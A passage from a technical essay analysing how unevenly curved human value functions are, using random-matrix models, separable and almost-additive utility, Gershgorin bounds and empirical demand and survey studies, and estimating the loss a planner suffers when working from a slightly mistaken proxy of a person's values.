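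The result also covers considerations that weight some dimensions more heavily than others, or that tend to weight certain dimensions together. If the covariance matrix of the weights has eigenvalues between c and C, then κ(A) is at most C/c times its value for independent weights. With m = 2n and C/c = 100, κ(A) is at most about 3,400, a limit that does not rise with n.

Their guarantee about averages depends on normally distributed entries. Sarkar and colleagues construct a smooth, thin-tailed distribution of entries for which every positive moment of κ(G) is infinite. Typical values of κ(G) depend much less on the distribution. For square matrices, the limiting distribution of the smallest eigenvalue is the same for a wide range of entry distributions.

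The n² growth is also sensitive to what we add to the considerations. In *Robust Market Interventions* (2024), one model of demand has households that value the characteristics of products, and each product supplies a bundle of characteristics. The curvature matrix in that model is a weighted average of the identity and a matrix of similarities between products. Suppose that we take the same kind of average here:

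A = (1 − α)I + α GGᵀ/m

The first term represents ordinary diminishing returns in each dimension. With m = n, the eigenvalues of GGᵀ/m run from almost 0 to 4, so those of A run from 1 − α to 1 + 3α. If the two terms have equal weight, κ is 5 for all large n. Even if the first term makes up only 1 per cent of the average, κ cannot grow much beyond 400. The n² growth therefore requires that all of people's diminishing returns come from the considerations.

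Suppose instead that G is partly systematic, the sum of a fixed matrix M and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. Cuesta-Albertos and Wschebor prove that for square matrices the mean of log κ(G) is then at most about

log n + log(‖M‖/(σ√n) + 4) + 1.85

where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of M. The bound holds even if M leaves some directions completely flat, because the noise gives those directions some curvature. When ‖M‖ is of order σ√n, the typical κ(A) therefore grows no faster than n².

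A budget reduces the median κ in the square model to roughly a fifth of its value without the budget. On a budget plane the planner has only n − 1 independent directions, but all n considerations still apply, so there is one more consideration than there are directions. For an (n − 1)-by-n matrix of this kind, the chance that the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ exceeds t is exactly exp(−(n − 1)t/2). The median κ is then about 2.9n², so it still grows as n².

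### The average multiplier

For a Wishart matrix, the average multiplier tr(A⁻¹)/n has a simple formula. Sarkar and colleagues use the fact that for any fixed direction u of length 1, uᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹u is the reciprocal of a chi-square variable with m − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of such a reciprocal is 1/(m − n − 1). Since A is GGᵀ divided by m, the expected average multiplier is

m / (m − n − 1)

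provided that m is at least n + 2. The curvatures of A average 1, so a person whose curvature was perfectly even would have a multiplier of 1.

| Considerations per dimension | κ for large n | Average multiplier for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 1,760 | 11 |
| 2 | about 34 | 2 |
| 10 | about 3.7 | 1.1 |

With two considerations per dimension, the loss from a random gradient error is thus only twice what it would be under even curvature. Even in the softest direction, where the curvature is about 0.086, the loss is multiplied by 11.7, which is less than κ suggests. The rest of the factor of 34 comes from the stiffest direction, where the curvature is 2.9 and gradient errors cause little loss.

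For m = n the expected multiplier is infinite, again because of rare draws. In a typical draw, the softest direction alone contributes κ/(4n), or about 3.4n, to the average. At n = 100 the multiplier is then about 340, while κ is in the hundreds of thousands. Typical losses in the square model grow in proportion to the number of values, n, not n².

### Why the scaling assumption decides the answer

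The table compares these models, using the large-n formulas throughout. The formulas are rough at n = 10, where they give a κ of 34 for m = 2n but a typical draw has about 25. The last row is for the case where there are as many considerations as pairs of dimensions, n(n − 1)/2.

| Ensemble | Assumption about values | κ at n = 10 | κ at n = 100 | κ at n = 1,000 | Does U stay concave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
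| Purely random symmetric matrix | No tendency to diminishing returns | undefined | undefined | undefined | Almost never |
| Unit diagonal, s = 0.05 | All pairs interact, equally strongly at any n | 1.9 | no finite limit | undefined | Until about n = 100 |
| Unit diagonal, s = 0.25/√n | Each dimension has a fixed total of interaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Wishart, m = n | Each new dimension brings one new consideration | 2,200 | 216,000 | 21.6 million | Yes, but nearly flat in places |
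| Wishart, m = n, averaged equally with the identity | The same, plus separate diminishing returns | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Wishart, m = 2n | Each new dimension brings two new considerations | 34 | 34 | 34 | Yes |
| Wishart, m = n(n − 1)/2 | Each new dimension brings one consideration for every existing dimension | 7.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Yes |

Every row describes a random matrix, yet κ can rise, stay level, fall or cease to exist as n grows, depending on how the strength of interactions or the number of considerations changes with n. Anyone who expects κ to grow with the number of values therefore has to defend a particular scaling.

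The scalings that make κ grow are hard to defend for long lists of values. If all pairs of values interacted with fixed strength, a person with several hundred value dimensions would have no best point. The square Wishart model requires the number of considerations to stay almost exactly equal to the number of dimensions, and no obvious feature of human psychology would keep them equal. It also requires that goods have no diminishing returns of their own. If there are fewer considerations than dimensions, κ is infinite at every n, so the uneven curvature again does not come from growth in n.

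## Separable concave utility and near-diagonal Hessians

Separable concave utility, the first structured alternative to the random-matrix null, leaves out interactions between values altogether:

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

If utility is separable, a concert is worth as much to a tired person as to a rested one. A is then diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the own curvatures aᵢ = −uᵢ″, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

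Other value functions for the same preferences usually have some nonzero cross-partials, but κ on the budget plane is the same for all of them.

### Growth without interactions

A new value dimension raises κ only if its own curvature is larger or smaller than all the existing ones. How fast κ grows therefore depends on how widely the own curvatures are spread. The table gives typical values when each new curvature is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The last column gives the average multiplier for large n, in units where the average curvature is 1.

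| Own curvatures | κ at n = 10 | κ at n = 100 | κ at n = 1,000 | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform between 1 and 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.5 | 4.7 | 12 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 22 | 150 | 650 | 2.7 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 2 | 470 | 23,000 | 430,000 | 55 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 13 | 143 | 1,440 | grows as log n |

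If the curvatures stay within a fixed range, κ is at most the upper end of that range divided by the lower end. If they follow a lognormal distribution, κ has no upper limit. With a log standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the curvatures lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, but the largest and smallest tend to become more extreme as the number of dimensions n increases. κ then grows roughly as exp(2√(2 ln n)), which is eventually slower than any positive power of n. The average multiplier hardly changes, because the extreme dimensions remain a small share of the total.

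The last row shows how κ can grow in proportion to n even without interactions. If curvatures can be arbitrarily close to zero, the smallest of a thousand curvatures is likely to be about a hundredth of the smallest of ten. Separability therefore does not guarantee a small κ, but it makes κ depend only on the n own curvatures and not on thousands of cross-partials. In particular, κ depends on how many things people value at an almost constant rate.

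As in the logarithmic example, a fixed budget can only lower these figures.

### What spending reveals about own curvature

Under separable utility, ordinary spending data contain information about the own curvatures. Let ρᵢ be the percentage by which the marginal value of category i falls when a person has 1 per cent more of it. In units proportional to the square root of each budget share, which gave κ = 1 for logarithmic utility, the curvature of category i is proportional to ρᵢ. So κ in these units is the largest ρᵢ divided by the smallest.

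When a person's income rises, the marginal value of money falls, and the person buys more of every category until each category's marginal value has fallen by the same percentage. Each 1 per cent of that fall requires buying 1/ρᵢ per cent more of category i. The income elasticity of a category, the percentage rise in purchases when income rises by 1 per cent, is therefore proportional to 1/ρᵢ.

Responses to price changes also provide an estimate of ρᵢ. If the price of a small category rises by 1 per cent, the marginal value of money hardly changes, so the person buys less of that category until its marginal value has risen by 1 per cent. The price elasticity is therefore about −1/ρᵢ.

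In this metric, then, utility has less curvature along luxuries than along necessities. If income elasticities run from 0.2 for the most basic category to 2 for the most luxurious, κ is 10. This holds only if utility is separable, which implies that the price elasticity of every small category is the same multiple of its income elasticity. We can test that implication.

### Small interactions and Gershgorin's bound

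Interactions between values may be small enough for A to be nearly diagonal. This is a weaker claim than that values never interact, which few people would make. A theorem of Semyon Gershgorin gives one way to define "small enough".

Choose units in which every own curvature is 1, and let r be the largest row sum of absolute off-diagonal entries. In other words, add up the strengths of all the interactions that each dimension has, and take the largest total. Now let v be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, and let vᵢ be its largest component in absolute value. Row i of the equation Av = λv is

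(λ − 1)vᵢ = −vᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼvⱼ

No vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, so the right-hand side is at most r|vᵢ| in size. Every eigenvalue therefore lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and if r is below 1,

κ ≤ (1 + r) / (1 − r)

The bound is 1.5 when r = 0.2 and 3 when r = 0.5. For the two kinds of holiday, dividing their interaction of 0.495 by their own curvature of 0.505 gives r = 0.980. The bound is then 100, which is exactly their κ.

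In other units the own curvatures differ, and the bound becomes

κ ≤ (largest aᵢ / smallest aᵢ) × (1 + r) / (1 − r)

The first factor comes from the dimensions taken separately and the second from their interactions. If both stay bounded as n grows, so does κ.

The theorem limits row sums, and row sums can be large even when every entry is small. Suppose that all pairs interact with strength 0.01. At n = 10, r is 0.09 and κ cannot exceed 1.2. At n = 100, r is 0.99 and the bound is 199. At n = 101 it disappears. The actual κ depends on the signs:

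| Interaction between every pair, n = 100 | Gershgorin's bound | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All complements (−0.01) | 199 | 101 |
| All substitutes (+0.01) | 199 | 2.0 |
| Random signs | 199 | about 1.5 |

The bound is much stricter than necessary when signs are random, because most of the interactions in a row cancel. If the interactions are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the bound requires s to be below about 1.25/n, but by the semicircle law U stays concave until s reaches about 1/(2√n). For complements, the theorem gives the exact limit, and U loses its strict maximum at n = 101 unless a budget rules out having more of everything.

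A long list of values can still have small row sums if most pairs do not interact. If each value interacts with at most four others, at a strength of at most 0.1, then r is at most 0.4 and κ is at most about 2.3, however long the list. The most important evidence is therefore how many others each value interacts with and how strongly.

### Almost additive preferences

Economists had a practical reason to care about small interactions between goods, since assuming there are none leaves far fewer unknowns to estimate. In *Formulation and Estimation of a Complete System of Demand Equations*, Zaman (1970) counts 110 price and income elasticities for ten goods. The standard restrictions of consumer theory reduce these to 54, which is still many to estimate from a few decades of annual data. Additive preferences, the economists' name for separable utility, reduce the unknowns to eleven: an income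 elasticity for each good and one number for how fast the marginal value of money falls.

This simplification greatly restricts demand. As Zaman notes, additivity rules out complements and inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer. The price of one good can still affect demand for others, because a more expensive good leaves less money for the rest, but additivity fixes the pattern of those effects. If the price of petrol rises, the percentage changes in demand for bread and for theatre tickets must be in the same ratio as their income elasticities.

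In 1964 Anton Barten proposed a compromise that he called almost additive preferences. In the definition Zaman gives, each cross-partial is a small constant cᵢⱼ times the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries. Barten took these constants to be below about 0.2 in his own empirical work. In units that make every own curvature 1, the constants are the off-diagonal entries of A, apart from sign. Economists can set a constant to zero if they have reason to think the two goods do not interact.

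"Small" here means small enough to use a simple approximation to the inverse of the Hessian, in which each off-diagonal entry depends only on the matching cᵢⱼ. Zaman was uneasy about this and thought someone should check how large the approximation's error is. He also asked what constants of 0.1 or 0.2 imply about the utility function.

Gershgorin's bound gives part of the answer. If every pair of goods has a constant of 0.2, r reaches 1 at six goods. If the goods are also all complements, κ is 6 with five goods, and U is flat in one direction with six. The approximation also fails at about six goods. For five goods with equal constants of 0.2, the first term it leaves out is already 60 per cent as large as the one it keeps. But if each good interacts with only two others, r is 0.4 for any number of goods. So Barten's condition on the size of the entries keeps A close to diagonal only if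 most of the constants are zero or the list of goods is short.

### Deaton's test of additivity

*A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences* (Deaton, 1974) derives and tests an approximate proportionality between price and income elasticities that holds for additive preferences in general. Deaton called it Pigou's law, after the economist who proposed it in 1910. The approximation is best for goods with small budget shares.

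His data covered British purchases of 37 non-durable commodities from 1954 to 1970. For each commodity, he regressed the logarithm of the quantity on the logarithms of real income and relative price, without imposing any link between the two elasticities. He then repeated the regressions with the commodities combined into eight broad groups.

If Pigou's law held, goods with higher income elasticities would also respond more strongly to their own prices. Deaton found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, and statistical tests rejected proportionality between income and own-price elasticities for a substantial number of commodities. The eight groups fitted the law no better than the 37 commodities, although economists had often defended additivity as reasonable for broad categories. Deaton called his regressions "very crude", so the individual elasticities deserve little trust.

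He next fitted an additive model, the linear expenditure system, to the same data. In this model each uᵢ is a weighted logarithm of consumption above a fixed amount. The data were not separable, and forcing a separable function to fit them distorted the estimates. For example, British rail travel was falling as incomes rose, and a rise in fares could explain much of the decline. But an additive model can give rail travel a high price elasticity only by also giving it a high income elasticity, which would predict growth. To match the decline, the model has to make rail travel an inferior good. Pigou's law then makes it a Giffen good, one that people buy more of when its price rises. The model classified almost a quarter of the 37 commodities this way.

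The fitted value function was therefore not concave. With additive utility, a normal good and an inferior good must have curvatures of opposite sign, so several of the fitted uᵢ curved upward. When two uᵢ curve upward, U has no maximum on the budget plane, because moving money from one of those goods to the other increases U.

Deaton did not take this to mean that A has large off-diagonal entries. He regarded cross-price effects as secondary for most practical purposes, and noted that economists can almost never measure all of them without prior information. He objected to additivity because it distorts the large effects of income and of a good's own price. In related work, he kept the additive pattern of cross-price effects but dropped the proportional link between price and income elasticities. Long-run British data rejected both sets of restrictions, so proportionality was not additivity's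 only problem.

The failure of Pigou's law is still evidence about the combined effect of interactions between goods. When goods interact, a good's response to its own price depends mainly on one diagonal entry of A⁻¹, while its response to income depends on the sum of the whole row. If a good is twice as responsive to its price as proportionality predicts, the off-diagonal entries in its row must add up to minus half of the diagonal entry. Many interactions that are each too weak to measure could produce this. Deaton's evidence is therefore consistent with small off-diagonal entries, but it does not support the small row sums that would keep κ close to the ratio of the own curvatures.

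These national figures also don't directly measure any one person's values. Theory requires symmetry in an individual's demand, but Zaman shows that national demand has it only if the distribution of income stays fixed and every consumer spends the same share of their budget on each commodity. So some of the departures from additivity could come from combining people with different tastes.

### Why tests of separability are rare

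Economists rely on separability far more often than they test it. Studies of supermarket purchases leave out the rest of the household's spending, and studies of consumption often ignore leisure. Each omission assumes that the goods left out do not affect trade-offs among those studied. In *Testing for separability is hard* (2014), Echenique argues that tests are lacking for a computational reason. He proves that deciding whether consumption data are consistent with separable preferences is computationally hard, so no test can be practical on all large data sets.

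This applies less strongly to the fully separable sum. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes additive from weak separability, in which only groups of goods are separate and goods within a group can interact freely. For additive separability, the data must satisfy linear conditions, which a computer can check directly. No fast test is known for weak separability, so the paper checks conditions that are necessary but not sufficient.

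One can also estimate demand functions first and test those. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) does this for two given groups of goods, because exact tests on choice data are again computationally hard. Under a condition on income effects, the groups are separable exactly when the table of compensated price responses between them has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A compensated response leaves out the effect of a price rise on purchasing power. Deaton similarly avoided the computational problem by testing a consequence of additivity on estimated elasticities.

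The hardness result therefore explains why economists have rarely tested separability in full generality. It is not evidence that preferences have strong interactions, and a failed separability test would not show the value of κ.

### The preference independence transformation

A different approach is to allow for interactions between goods and look for combinations of goods that do not interact. Richard Brooks and Henri Theil developed this approach around 1970 and called it the preference independence transformation. Theil and Laitinen (2011), in *The independence transformation*, first printed in 1981, describe it as a constrained version of principal component analysis, the standard method for replacing correlated variables with uncorrelated ones. The aim was to find the basic wants behind purchases, such as the warmth and light for which a household buys gas and electricity.

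The calculation begins with a demand system, usually the Rotterdam model, which relates changes in the quantity of each good to changes in total spending and in all prices. Its coefficients give an estimate of A⁻¹ in money units, up to scale. Call this matrix N, and let W be the diagonal matrix of budget shares. The transformation then finds the numbers λ and vectors v that satisfy

Nv = λWv

Each solution defines a transformed good, which is a combination of the original goods. Utility is separable in the transformed goods near the current choice, so the earlier argument about income applies to them. The λ of each transformed good is its income elasticity and is inversely proportional to its curvature. The largest λ divided by the smallest is therefore κ in the budget-share metric, estimated with all interactions included.

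If interactions are weak, the transformed goods are nearly the original ones. Theil (1980), in *The Independence Transformation under Almost Additivity*, finds that each transformed good then corresponds to one observed good. Mixing between two goods is inversely proportional to the difference between their income elasticities. Weak interactions can therefore thoroughly mix two goods of similar curvature while having little effect on κ. In two dimensions with curvatures 1 and 1.1, an interaction of 0.1 turns the soft direction by 32 degrees but only raises κ from 1.1 to 1.24. If the curvatures are 1 and 3, the same interaction turns the soft direction by 3 degrees and raises κ from 3 to 3.02. A planner who ignored small interactions could thus estimate κ well but misidentify the soft direction.

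### Energy use in American homes

Diallo (2013), in *Uncovering Basic Wants Using the Rotterdam and AIDS Models*, applied the transformation to monthly American data on household use of electricity, natural gas, heating oil and liquefied petroleum gas from 1995 to 2010. The study's income elasticities are measured against total spending on energy, not household income. Dividing the largest by the smallest gives an estimate of κ for the four fuels.

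| Month | Gas as a share of energy spending | Income elasticities of the transformed goods | κ | Mean elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1995 | 36% | 1.87, 0.89, 0.16, 0.04 | about 45 | 0.74 |
| July 1995 | 11% | 5.63, 0.68, 0.17, 0.05 | about 110 | 1.6 |
| September 2002 | 10% | 6.56, 0.68, 0.13, 0.05 | about 125 | 1.9 |
| March 2010 | 34% | 1.97, 0.89, 0.08, 0.05 | about 40 | 0.75 |
| August 2010 | 8% | 7.85, 0.71, 0.09, 0.08 | about 100 | 2.2 |

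κ more than doubled between February and July 1995, but this was not a change in estimated tastes. The Rotterdam model uses the same matrix N in every month. Only the budget shares changed, as households stopped heating their homes, and the budget shares are the metric.

The last column is the average multiplier relative to that of a household whose income elasticities are all 1, and whose curvature would therefore be perfectly even. This multiplier never goes much above 2, even when κ is over 100. Much of the unevenness comes from very stiff directions, where gradient errors cause little loss. The stiffest direction in February 1995 is almost entirely an exchange of heating oil for electricity.

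Diallo's estimates also show how much of κ comes from interactions. Inverting N for the three fuels that the model allows to interact, and scaling the own curvatures to 1, gives off-diagonal entries of A with sizes 0.73 (electricity and heating oil), 0.18 (heating oil and gas) and 0.03 (electricity and gas). Their largest row sum is about 0.9, which gives a Gershgorin bound of 20. The κ of the scaled matrix is 7, so these fuels are far from almost additive in Barten's sense.

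The interactions add little to κ in the budget-share metric. In February 1995, the largest own curvature among the four fuels is about 37 times the smallest, and the interactions raise κ only to about 45. The strongest interaction is between heating oil and electricity, whose own curvatures differ by a factor of about ten, so it changes the largest and smallest eigenvalues only slightly. In this example, a diagonal approximation would fail a test of additivity but still give roughly the right κ.

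The estimate depends on a strong assumption, however. Choice data alone do not determine the full matrix N, because different value functions can represent the same preferences. To determine N, Diallo assumed that petroleum gas does not interact with the other three fuels. A statistical test narrowly failed to reject this assumption (p = 0.078).

Without the assumption, only the curvature on the budget plane is available, and the estimates of it conflict with concavity. Diallo's compensated price coefficients are −0.857 for electricity, −0.006 for petroleum gas and 0.105 between the two. If U has a maximum, the square of the cross-price coefficient cannot exceed the product of the other two, but it is about twice as large. The estimated value function therefore curves upward in some feasible direction and has no κ. Sampling error may explain the conflict, since the coefficient for petroleum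 gas is about two standard errors from the value that would remove it. Diallo had also lagged two of the prices by three months, after a first attempt gave petroleum gas a coefficient of the wrong sign.

Diallo applied a similar transformation to the Almost Ideal Demand System, another standard demand model, to see whether it would yield the same basic wants, and judged the result inconclusive. The range of 40 to 125 is therefore best read as one worked example for four closely related goods, and it cannot show how κ changes as the list of values grows.

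### Measuring one cross-partial at a time

Demand data cover things with prices, but many of the interactions that matter to a planner involve health, time or relationships. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo measured one of these interactions in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013) by estimating how the marginal utility of consumption changes as health gets worse.

In principle, illness could lower the marginal utility of consumption by making travel and restaurants less enjoyable, or raise it by making domestic help more valuable. Finkelstein and her colleagues used repeated surveys of older Americans from the Health and Retirement Study, with reported well-being as a proxy for utility. They compared how strongly well-being rises with permanent income among people in good and poor health. They found that marginal utility is 10 to 25 per cent lower when a person's count of chronic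 diseases is one standard deviation higher. Health and consumption are therefore complements, and the corresponding entry of A is negative.

This interaction is large by one simple standard. If utility is logarithmic in consumption, marginal utility falls by 10 per cent when consumption rises by 11 per cent, and by 25 per cent when it rises by a third. So one standard deviation of extra illness lowers the value of an additional dollar about as much as consuming 11 to 33 per cent more.

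To compare it with Barten's constants, we would also need the curvature of U in health itself. If we measure utility so that 1 per cent more consumption adds 0.01, and h is the extra harm each further standard deviation of illness does compared with the one before, then the scaled entry is between 0.10/√h and 0.25/√h in size. It falls below 0.2 only if h exceeds 0.25 for the low estimate and about 1.6 for the high one. The evidence on health and consumption therefore establishes the entry's sign more firmly than its scaled size.

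The scale on which people report well-being also affects the measured cross-partial. If people compress the top of the scale, reported well-being is a concave function of U, and the φ″ term in the formula for changing representations lowers the measured cross-partial. The true complementarity would then be stronger than the estimate. Stretching the top of the scale would have the opposite effect.

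Choices between gambles avoid this problem, provided that people rank gambles by expected utility. Consider two gambles on the toss of a coin. In one, heads brings good health and a high income, and tails brings poor health and a low income. In the other, heads brings good health and a low income, and tails brings poor health and a high income. Each separate outcome is equally likely in both gambles, so a person with separable utility is indifferent between them. The difference in expected utility is

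½ [U(good, high) + U(poor, low) − U(good, low) − U(poor, high)]

which is half the cross-partial summed over the whole range of health and income. Someone who prefers the second gamble, a preference that economists call correlation aversion, has a negative cross-partial on average and treats health and income as substitutes. The complementarity that Finkelstein and her colleagues found predicts a preference for the first gamble. An experimenter can measure the strength of the interaction by adding money to the less attractive gamble until the person is indifferent. But a person who dreads the worst outcome more than expected utility allows would also choose the second gamble, so the choice can reflect attitudes to risk as well as interactions between values.

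Both methods work best for strong interactions between a few important things. But if all pairs in a list of a hundred values were complements, a scaled interaction of 0.01 would raise κ to 101. At that strength, a change in one value affects the marginal value of a second only a hundredth as much as an equal change in the second does. The estimates for health and consumption, which differ from one another by a factor of 2.5, are much too imprecise to detect an effect this small.

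## Values with few effective dimensions

Nobody would need to measure thousands of weak interactions if people's values depended on only a few combinations of the things they list. Someone might name gas, electricity, blankets and thick curtains as separate concerns but care only about being warm. The value function then has the form

U(x) = f(Bᵀx)

where B is a matrix with n rows and k columns, and k is much smaller than n. Each column of B contains the weights of one combination, such as how much warmth a unit of each item provides, and f scores the k totals.

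By the chain rule, the Hessian of U is BFBᵀ, where F is the k-by-k Hessian of f. This matrix has rank at most k, so it has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. U is therefore flat in at least n − k directions, and κ over all n dimensions is infinite. If a hundred value dimensions matter only through five combinations, U is flat in at least 95 directions.

The model of random considerations gave the same result when there were fewer considerations than dimensions. This also holds when the considerations are not quadratic. *Concentration of Non-Isotropic Random Tensors* (Even and Massoulié, 2021) gives the Hessian of an average of m functions ℓ(aᵢ·x), each of which depends on x only through one weighted total. The Hessian is the average of the matrices ℓ″(aᵢ·x) aᵢaᵢᵀ, so its rank is at most m at every x. The paper applies the formula to machine learning, where the aᵢ are data points, but the algebra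 is the same for considerations.

A low-rank value function does not always produce a low-rank curvature matrix A, because curved constraints add their own curvature, as in Neth's two-feature example. The calculations below assume linear constraints.

### Exactly flat directions

The loss formula ½gᵀA⁻¹g does not apply when there is a flat direction, because A then has no inverse. If the proxy has even a slight slope along that direction, the planner moves as far as possible, but f(Bᵀx) does not change, so the loss is zero. For example, a planner might badly misread a person's wishes and replace their gas heating with electric, but this does no harm if the warmth and cost stay the same.

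This argument holds only if U is flat over the whole distance, not just at the optimum. The function −x⁴ has zero curvature at its peak, but moving 2 away from the peak still lowers its value by 16.

Costs can also turn a flat direction into a slope. If gas is cheaper than electricity for the same warmth, it is best to heat only with gas, and each unit of electricity wastes a small amount of money c. Let R be the largest possible switch from gas to electricity. If a planner's proxy overvalues electricity by e per unit, the planner switches completely once e exceeds c and loses cR, which is less than eR.

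The limit eR holds for any value function if the gradient error is constant. The proxy is then V(x) = U(x) + g·x. The planner's choice x̂ scores at least as high on V as the true best point x* does, which gives

U(x*) − U(x̂) ≤ g·(x̂ − x*)

The loss is therefore at most the length of the gradient error times the distance the planner moves, so if the feasible range is finite, the loss is finite even when κ is infinite.

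### Nearly flat directions

A person who cares mainly about warmth might still slightly prefer one kind of heater. Suppose that U has a small curvature ε in some direction, that the gradient error along it is e, and that the planner can move at most R from the best point. Without the limit, the planner would move e/ε. The loss is therefore

- e²/(2ε) if ε is at least e/R, because the planner stops before reaching the limit
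- εR²/2 if ε is below e/R, because the planner goes all the way to the limit.

As ε falls, the loss rises to eR/2 at ε = e/R and then falls to zero. The table shows this for e = 0.1 and R = 10, with κ calculated against a stiff direction of curvature 1.

| Curvature ε | κ | Shift of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 |
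| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 0 | infinite | 10 | 0 |

The earlier example of a soft direction, with curvature 0.01 and a gradient error of 0.1, is the worst case for this range. A κ of 10,000 causes no more loss here than a κ of 1. If the range is 100 instead of 10, the worst case moves to a curvature of 0.001, where the loss is 5. The same error can therefore do more damage when a planner has more resources or options.

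Low dimensionality protects the person if the remaining directions are flat enough, meaning that εR²/2 is small and the person would hardly mind a move across the whole feasible range. The number of such directions also matters, because losses add up. If 95 directions each have a curvature of 0.0001 and an error of 10, the loss is only 0.005 in each direction, but the total loss is 0.475.

The other form of protection is a proxy whose errors have no component in the soft directions. If the planner knows B and is wrong only about f, the proxy is also a function of Bᵀx. Its gradient error is then a combination of the columns of B, so the planner has no reason to move along a flat direction. The problem has only k dimensions, and its κ is that of A restricted to the span of B's columns.

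The planner loses this protection by getting B slightly wrong. Suppose only one combination matters, so that U = −½(b·x)² for some unit vector b, and the proxy uses a direction b̂ that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from b. The proxy is exactly flat along the direction perpendicular to b̂ in the plane containing both, so the planner might move along it for another purpose, such as saving money. The true curvature along that direction is sin²(0.1), or about 0.01, so moving 10 units lowers U by about 0.5.

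### Counting effective dimensions

One common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio. If A has eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, it is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The ratio is n if all n curvatures are equal, and k if k of them are equal and the rest are zero. Suppose five of a hundred directions have curvature 1 and the other 95 share some smaller curvature. The last column gives the total loss if the gradient error is 0.1 in every direction and the planner can move up to 10 in each.

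| Curvature of the other 95 | κ | Participation ratio | Average multiplier | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 35 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.1 | 95 | 47.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 950 | 4.8 |
| 0 | infinite | 5 | infinite | 0.025 |

The participation ratio cannot replace κ or the average multiplier, because it depends mainly on the stiff directions, while gradient errors cause most of the loss in the soft ones. Two people with ratios of 7.1 and 5 would each appear to have a handful of values, but their losses would differ by a factor of about 1,900.

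The participation ratio can also be much smaller than the number of directions that carry nearly all the curvature. If one direction has curvature 1 and 99 have curvature 0.01, the ratio is 3.9, but it takes about ninety directions to account for 95 per cent of the total. The measure that Even and Massoulié use, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, is 1.99 here. They note that MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, lies in a space of 712 dimensions but has an effective dimension below 3. This means that one direction accounts for more than a third of the variation, but more than three directions may still be needed to describe a digit.

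Like κ, the participation ratio depends on the error metric. In the example of logarithmic utility with a hundred spending categories and weights proportional to 1/i, the ratio is 75 in money units, 100 in units of the square root of the budget share, and 16 if equal percentage changes count as equal. Diallo's estimates for household fuels in February 1995 give about 1.6 effective dimensions out of four in the budget-share metric. Unlike these figures, most research that finds few dimensions in human preferences does not measure curvature.

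### Twenty-one behaviours and six components

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, asked how many separate traits lie behind the many quirks that behavioural economists have found in people's decisions. In spring 2016 they gave an online survey to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. It measured 21 behaviours: eight concerning other people, nine concerning risk and uncertainty, three forms of overconfidence, and patience. Answers affected payment wherever possible, and participants earned about $9 on average. The survey measured many behaviours twice, which let the researchers correct for random error in the answers.

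Principal component analysis reduced the 21 behaviours to six components. One was generosity. People who gave more money to a stranger also tended to trust more and to return more of what others had entrusted to them, and the correlations among these measures ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. The other five components were willingness to punish, aversion to uncertain odds, overconfidence, and two kinds of attitude to risk, one of which went together with dislike of inequality.

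The number of components, six, depends partly on what the survey included. Chapman and colleagues had to leave out behaviours that take a long time to measure, such as taste for competition, and adding behaviours unrelated to the rest would have required more components. More importantly, the components describe which behaviours go together across people. A strong generosity component means that people who are generous in one way tend to be generous in others, but it doesn't measure how quickly the value of giving declines as one person gives more.

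The survey's lottery questions bear on curvature because, in the standard economic model, attitudes to lotteries reflect the curvature of the utility of money. The answers formed two largely independent clusters. One contained the lowest price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the sure sums they considered as good as various lotteries. The other contained the highest price they would pay for a ticket and the prizes that would make a lottery as good as a sure sum. If both clusters measured the curvature of the same function, the same people would be risk-averse in both.

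Chapman and colleagues did not convert the answers into utility parameters because a few participants gave extreme answers that would imply enormous curvature, and these values would have dominated the correlations. If a short survey cannot reliably estimate one diagonal entry of A for one person, it is unlikely to estimate the rest of the matrix.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, around a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Two axes summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against concern for others. The original theory had ten values, and a later version has 19.

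Researchers have since given a questionnaire on the 19 values to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. They mapped the values so that those with similar patterns of answers lay close together, and found the predicted order around the circle. But in a comparison of 38 countries using an earlier questionnaire, such maps departed further from the theory in less developed countries.

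A two-dimensional map is compatible with people having more than two values. Statistical models of the 49-group data could distinguish almost all of the 19 values in every group. For example, if half of the variance in each value's score follows an ideal circle and the other half is specific to that value, the two axes account for 55 per cent of the total variance, and the participation ratio is about 6.

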